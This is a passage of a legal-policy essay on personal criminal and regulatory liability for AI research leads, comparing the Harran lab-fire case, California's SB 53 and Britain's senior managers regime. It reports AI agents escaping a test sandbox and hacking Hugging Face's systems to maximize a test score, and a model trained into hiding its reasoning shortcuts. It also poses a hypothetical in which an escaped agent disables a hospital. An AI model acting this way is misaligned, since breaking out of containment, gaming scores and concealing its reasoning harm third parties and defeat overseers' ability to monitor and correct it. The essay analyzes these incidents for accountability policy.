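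An accident in July 2026 was much closer to Harran's situation. OpenAI was running an internal cybersecurity test when its AI agents broke out of the test environment and into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to an article on Mondaq, nobody directed the agents to do this, and breaking in was the fastest route to a high test score. Anthropic soon disclosed that its models had also gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

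The known official responses to the OpenAI break-in were civil or political:

- Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, as Stan (2026) reported in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*.
- Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena under consumer protection law, according to Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*.
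- Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and called the decisions of OpenAI's leadership "reckless", according to Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*.

A public interest law group also sued OpenAI, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The suit asks a court to stop the agents from hacking again. OpenAI called it without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, so a criminal inquiry is possible, but no charges against anyone at OpenAI have become public.

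Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said it was a mistake that the law did not cover the break-in (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill by Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), would count any loss of control.

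A human who did what the agents did in the break-in would probably have violated the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to the British law firm Mishcon de Reya. But prosecutors would have to prove intentional or knowing access, and no human at OpenAI seems to have intended the break-in. Even the provision on reckless damage requires intentional access. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, ask whether a company could be liable at all when the "actor" is an AI agent.

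Prosecutors could not easily treat a research lead as an accomplice either. An accomplice assists or encourages somebody else's crime, as Just Security explains in a guide to criminal liability for generative AI. An AI agent is not a person in law, so there may be no such crime for the lead to have assisted. Mishcon de Reya asks whether Britain needs an offense of negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real-world cyber harm. Prosecutors could use such an offense against a careless research lead without proving that he or she wanted the break-in.

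### A hypothetical case

Nobody appears to have published a comparison between Harran's prosecution and the position of AI research leads. The following case is hypothetical and modeled on his.

A company in California tests AI agents that find flaws in software. Its published safety framework requires a containment test before each round of experiments, to check that the agents cannot reach the internet. On 2 March, the company's safety team writes to a research lead that her group has stopped running the test. She replies that the group's computers are overloaded and asks to resume the test in six weeks, when the group moves to new ones. The safety team agrees. On 30 March, an agent reaches the internet and disables a hospital's computers, and two patients die because their treatment is delayed.

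| Element | Harran's case | Hypothetical case |
|---|---|---|
| Control | He hired and supervised Sangji | Holds if the lead could stop the experiments; weaker if others approved them |
| A set standard | State workplace safety standards | Mostly fails: the company wrote the rule, and breaking it is not a crime |
| Notice | An inspection report seven weeks before the fire | Holds: a written warning, which the lead answered |
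| Causation | Disputed | Uncertain, but the evidence could be better |
| Protected victim | An employee | Fails under section 6425 |

**Control.** Judge Lomeli relied on Harran's authority to recruit and hire his staff. A research lead at an AI company may have similar authority over her team but much less over everything else. A security team may have built the test environment, another group may run the computers, and an executive may have set the deadline that made the test seem too slow. Section 6425 does not require sole control, so sharing a decision is not a complete defense. But each person could plausibly blame the others, and a jury might find it hard to decide who was responsible. The case against the lead would be much stronger if company records showed that she could have halted the experiments herself.

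Prosecutors accused Harran of violating regulations that the state had written, whereas SB 53 mostly leaves the content of safety rules to the companies. According to an analysis of an earlier draft for the California State Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for their safety plans. The state could fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but it could not charge the research lead with a crime for that violation. A company could also reduce its risk of a fine by promising less in its framework.

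SB 53 also has no clause like the one in section 6425 that extends liability to employees who control a workplace. Harran argued that he could not violate a standard addressed to employers, and the courts never finally settled the question. A research lead would have a much stronger version of that argument, because SB 53 places its duties on developers and does not extend the fines to their staff.

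Even a law that covered individuals would have to define adequate testing, which is difficult while the methods are still changing. The clothing standard in Harran's case was vague too, but chemists had years of experience with tert-butyllithium and a published method for handling it. AI researchers have less experience and guidance to draw on. Containment is probably one of the easier cases, because two companies disclosed similar failures in July 2026, and a lead who skipped a containment test after that could hardly claim the danger was unknown.

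The hypothetical case against the research lead is strongest on notice. Harran could say that he doubted Wheatley's finding and that his e-mail had asked only to postpone a meeting. The research lead knew the test was not running, because she confirmed it and asked to continue without it.

The safety team's agreement to wait helps her, as Wheatley's helped Harran, because she could argue that she had asked the experts and they had seen no urgent danger. The strength of that argument would depend on whether the safety team could grant exceptions. If the framework reserved that decision for a senior executive, the agreement would show only that both groups had ignored the rule. It might also matter whether the lead had told the safety team what her agents could do.

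To establish causation, prosecutors would have to prove that the missing test would have prevented the deaths. The lead's lawyers could argue that the agent might have passed the test and escaped later, or that the hospital should have had better defenses. But investigators might have more evidence than they did at UCLA, where the syringe had melted, because they could read the agent's logs. The 15 attorneys general sought to preserve similar evidence when they asked OpenAI to keep notes that one of its agents had written about escaping its controls.

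They could also run the missing test on the same model. Suppose the model failed in 70 of 100 attempts. This would suggest the test would more likely than not have caught the problem, which is often sufficient in a civil case but would leave a lot of doubt in a criminal one.

Section 6425 protects only employees, so prosecutors could not use it for the patients' deaths, whatever the other evidence showed. Nor could they have used it against a professor whose unpaid student died. This limit matters far more for AI, because a software failure can injure people who have never heard of the company.

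Prosecutors could still consider involuntary manslaughter, but they would have to show that the lead was criminally negligent, meaning so reckless that a reasonable person would have seen a high risk of death or serious injury. The safety team's relaxed reply would make this difficult. If the agent had instead caused $2 billion in damage without hurting anyone, manslaughter would not be available either, and prosecutors would struggle to prove the intent required by computer crime law.

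Another possibility is section 387 of California's Penal Code, a 1990 law on concealed dangers that university safety managers presented under the heading "Be a Manager, Go to Jail". Managers normally have 15 days to report such a danger and warn affected employees. The law counts people with authority over research or testing as managers, so it fits a research lead better than SB 53 does. But the lead in this case knew that a test was missing, not that the agents could escape. The law also covers only dangers that fall under the agencies it lists, which mostly regulate things like workplaces, food and vehicles, so it probably would not cover an escaped AI agent.

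The case would look much more like Harran's if the missing test had been a check on a robot's emergency stop and the robot had killed a technician. The victim would then be an employee, state standards on workplace hazards would apply, and the written warning would help prove willfulness.

### When AI systems lead part of the research

The hypothetical lead decided for herself to skip the test, but AI systems are leading a growing share of AI research. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models. It does not show how often an AI system decides whether to run a safety test.

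If an AI agent skipped the containment test, the research lead might have full control over the project without knowing that anything was wrong. Prosecutors could not charge the agent, and they would struggle to show that the lead had acted willfully. Harran's defense had a similar argument, that he had relied on Hurley, but Langerman said Harran still had to make sure the training was appropriate. A court could also expect a research lead to check an AI agent's work, though this becomes less realistic as agents produce more work.

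The defense would be weaker if the lead had arranged not to know. A lead who told an agent to handle all safety messages and never looked at them might be guilty of willful blindness, which courts can treat as knowledge. But if the lead was just busy, prosecutors would probably have only evidence of carelessness.

### Would research leads hide their mistakes?

A disclosure Google made in October 2026 is a useful test of the critics' worry that prosecution makes people hide their mistakes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalized a model for writing about shortcuts in its reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but this did not mean it took fewer. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

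Google did not have to describe this error so openly, and other developers could learn from it. A lawyer might advise against publication if the person in charge of the training run could go to prison. The disclosure alone would not show a crime, because the error was an accident and Google reported no injuries. But if the same model later concealed something that led to a death, prosecutors could use the document to show what the company's researchers had known, as they used Wheatley's report against Harran.

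The disclosure shows that a company will sometimes publish an embarrassing mistake when the law threatens only the company. It can't show whether Google would have done so if its staff had faced personal liability. The training error resembles the critics' worry, since a penalty meant for bad conduct was applied to the record of that conduct, which made the conduct harder to see. This is only an analogy between language models and people, but it suggests that a law should punish people for skipping a test while protecting reports that the test was skipped.

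The Hugging Face break-in is weaker evidence because the attack was already public when OpenAI identified itself as the source, so the company could not be sure of keeping its role secret. OpenAI identified itself on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face announced the attack (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). By early September, OpenAI and the research groups METR and Redwood Research had published accounts of what went wrong (Frazier, Salib and Patja, 2026, *Peter Salib on the Legal and Policy Ramifications*). OpenAI published its account despite the threat of legal action by 15 states.

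Employees who report problems need protection too, especially if they might be accusing their own boss of a crime. California's SB 53 protects some of them from retaliation and lets those who sue successfully recover their lawyers' fees. But late amendments narrowed the group that qualifies (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). The protection for reporting catastrophic risks mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. The safety team in the hypothetical case would probably qualify, but an ordinary engineer who noticed the missing test might not.

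### Arguments for and against personal liability

The simplest argument for personal liability is that the fines are too small. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. A company could reasonably treat that as a business expense, but a research lead sentenced to prison would have to serve the time personally. Personal liability might also give an internal safety team more leverage, for the same reason it might help a university's safety office.

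Opponents argue that AI is changing too fast for criminal rules. AEI calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) says that governments that act too early may lock in ineffective policies, while those that wait leave people exposed to serious risks. It explains that SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while the government checks their claims. Neither argument is specifically about prison terms, but both are stronger when applied to them, because people should be able to know in advance what conduct is criminal.

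California had a small version of this dispute over SB 1047, the AI safety bill that Wiener wrote before SB 53. The bill at first required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Y Combinator, a startup investor, warned in 2024 that software developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how others would misuse their work. Wiener replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie, so an honest mistake would not count. He was right about the law, but he removed the criminal penalty anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. The University of California's campus safety directors had signed certificates under penalty of perjury twice a year for four years, but they were certifying compliance with written terms, not predicting how a new technology would behave.

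Personal liability can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this a "moral crumple zone", in which a human with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure. In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable but charged Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators blamed her inattention but also found that Uber's poor safety culture had contributed.

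Vasquez had far less power than Harran, who ran his own laboratory. Her case shows that prosecutors can already charge an individual when an experimental AI system kills a member of the public. But the easiest person to charge may be the one closest to the accident, which at an AI company could be a junior engineer who started the experiment. A law aimed at research leads would have to identify who was actually in charge, preferably before an accident happened.

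*Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, by the legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch (2019), discusses having companies name a "responsible person" for an AI system, who could be legally liable for failing to take proper care. British banks already have to name responsible people in a similar way.

### The British rules for senior bankers

After the financial crisis of 2008, a British parliamentary commission complained that top bankers had escaped blame by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". Parliament responded with the senior managers regime, which began for banks in 2016 and later covered most other financial firms. It works roughly like this:

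1. The firm divides its main responsibilities among named senior managers.
2. Each manager has a written statement of what he or she is responsible for, and a regulator has to approve the manager for the job.
3. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator looks at what that manager did to prevent it.
4. The regulator can fine or ban a manager who did not take the steps that it could reasonably expect from someone in that position. The regulator has to prove this.

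A senior manager can be imprisoned only under a separate offense, for making a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail. There is no known prosecution for this offense.

In April 2018, TSB, a British bank, moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers lost access to their money. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The following year, one of them used the regime to fine Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he had not made sure the bank properly supervised the supplier running the transfer, and that he had relied too much on the supplier's assurances that it was ready.

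The regulator did not have to show that Abarca had willfully broken a rule. Harran's reliance on Hurley was a good argument against willfulness, but it would have been a much weaker defense under this test. The regime also does not require a death or an injured employee. In the hypothetical AI case, a regulator could have acted as soon as it found that the company had broken its containment rule, before any agent reached a hospital. The lead, or the executive above her, would have had to explain why the experiments continued during the six-week delay. Pausing them until the move might well have been a reasonable step.

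The regime still deals with shared decisions imperfectly. Naming one manager makes it harder for everyone to blame everyone else, but it can also turn that manager into another crumple zone, blamed for decisions somebody else makes. It was also slow in Abarca's case, where the fine came five years after the failure. In a 2020 survey by the Bank of England's regulator, about 95% of firms said the regime had improved behavior, but they were assessing themselves and knew their regulator would read the answers. In 2025, the government proposed making the regime less burdensome after complaints about paperwork and slow approvals.

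It already applies to banks that use AI, although how it applies is not entirely clear. In January 2026, a House of Commons committee asked the financial regulator to explain by the end of the year how much senior managers need to know about the AI systems they are responsible for.

AI companies have begun to formally assign responsibilities, but with much weaker consequences. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to decide who is responsible for managing systemic risks at each level of the organization. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required companies to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Neither the code nor the bill set personal penalties for those people.

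An American version of the British regime would need a regulator that could approve and remove managers. British banks need a license to operate, but American AI companies can train a model without one. It would also need rules written by someone other than the companies, or a manager could avoid trouble by weakening the safety framework. It might still not cover every research lead. British regulators approve only the most senior people, and most other staff fall under general conduct rules, so the named person in the hypothetical case might be an executive who had never heard of the missing test.
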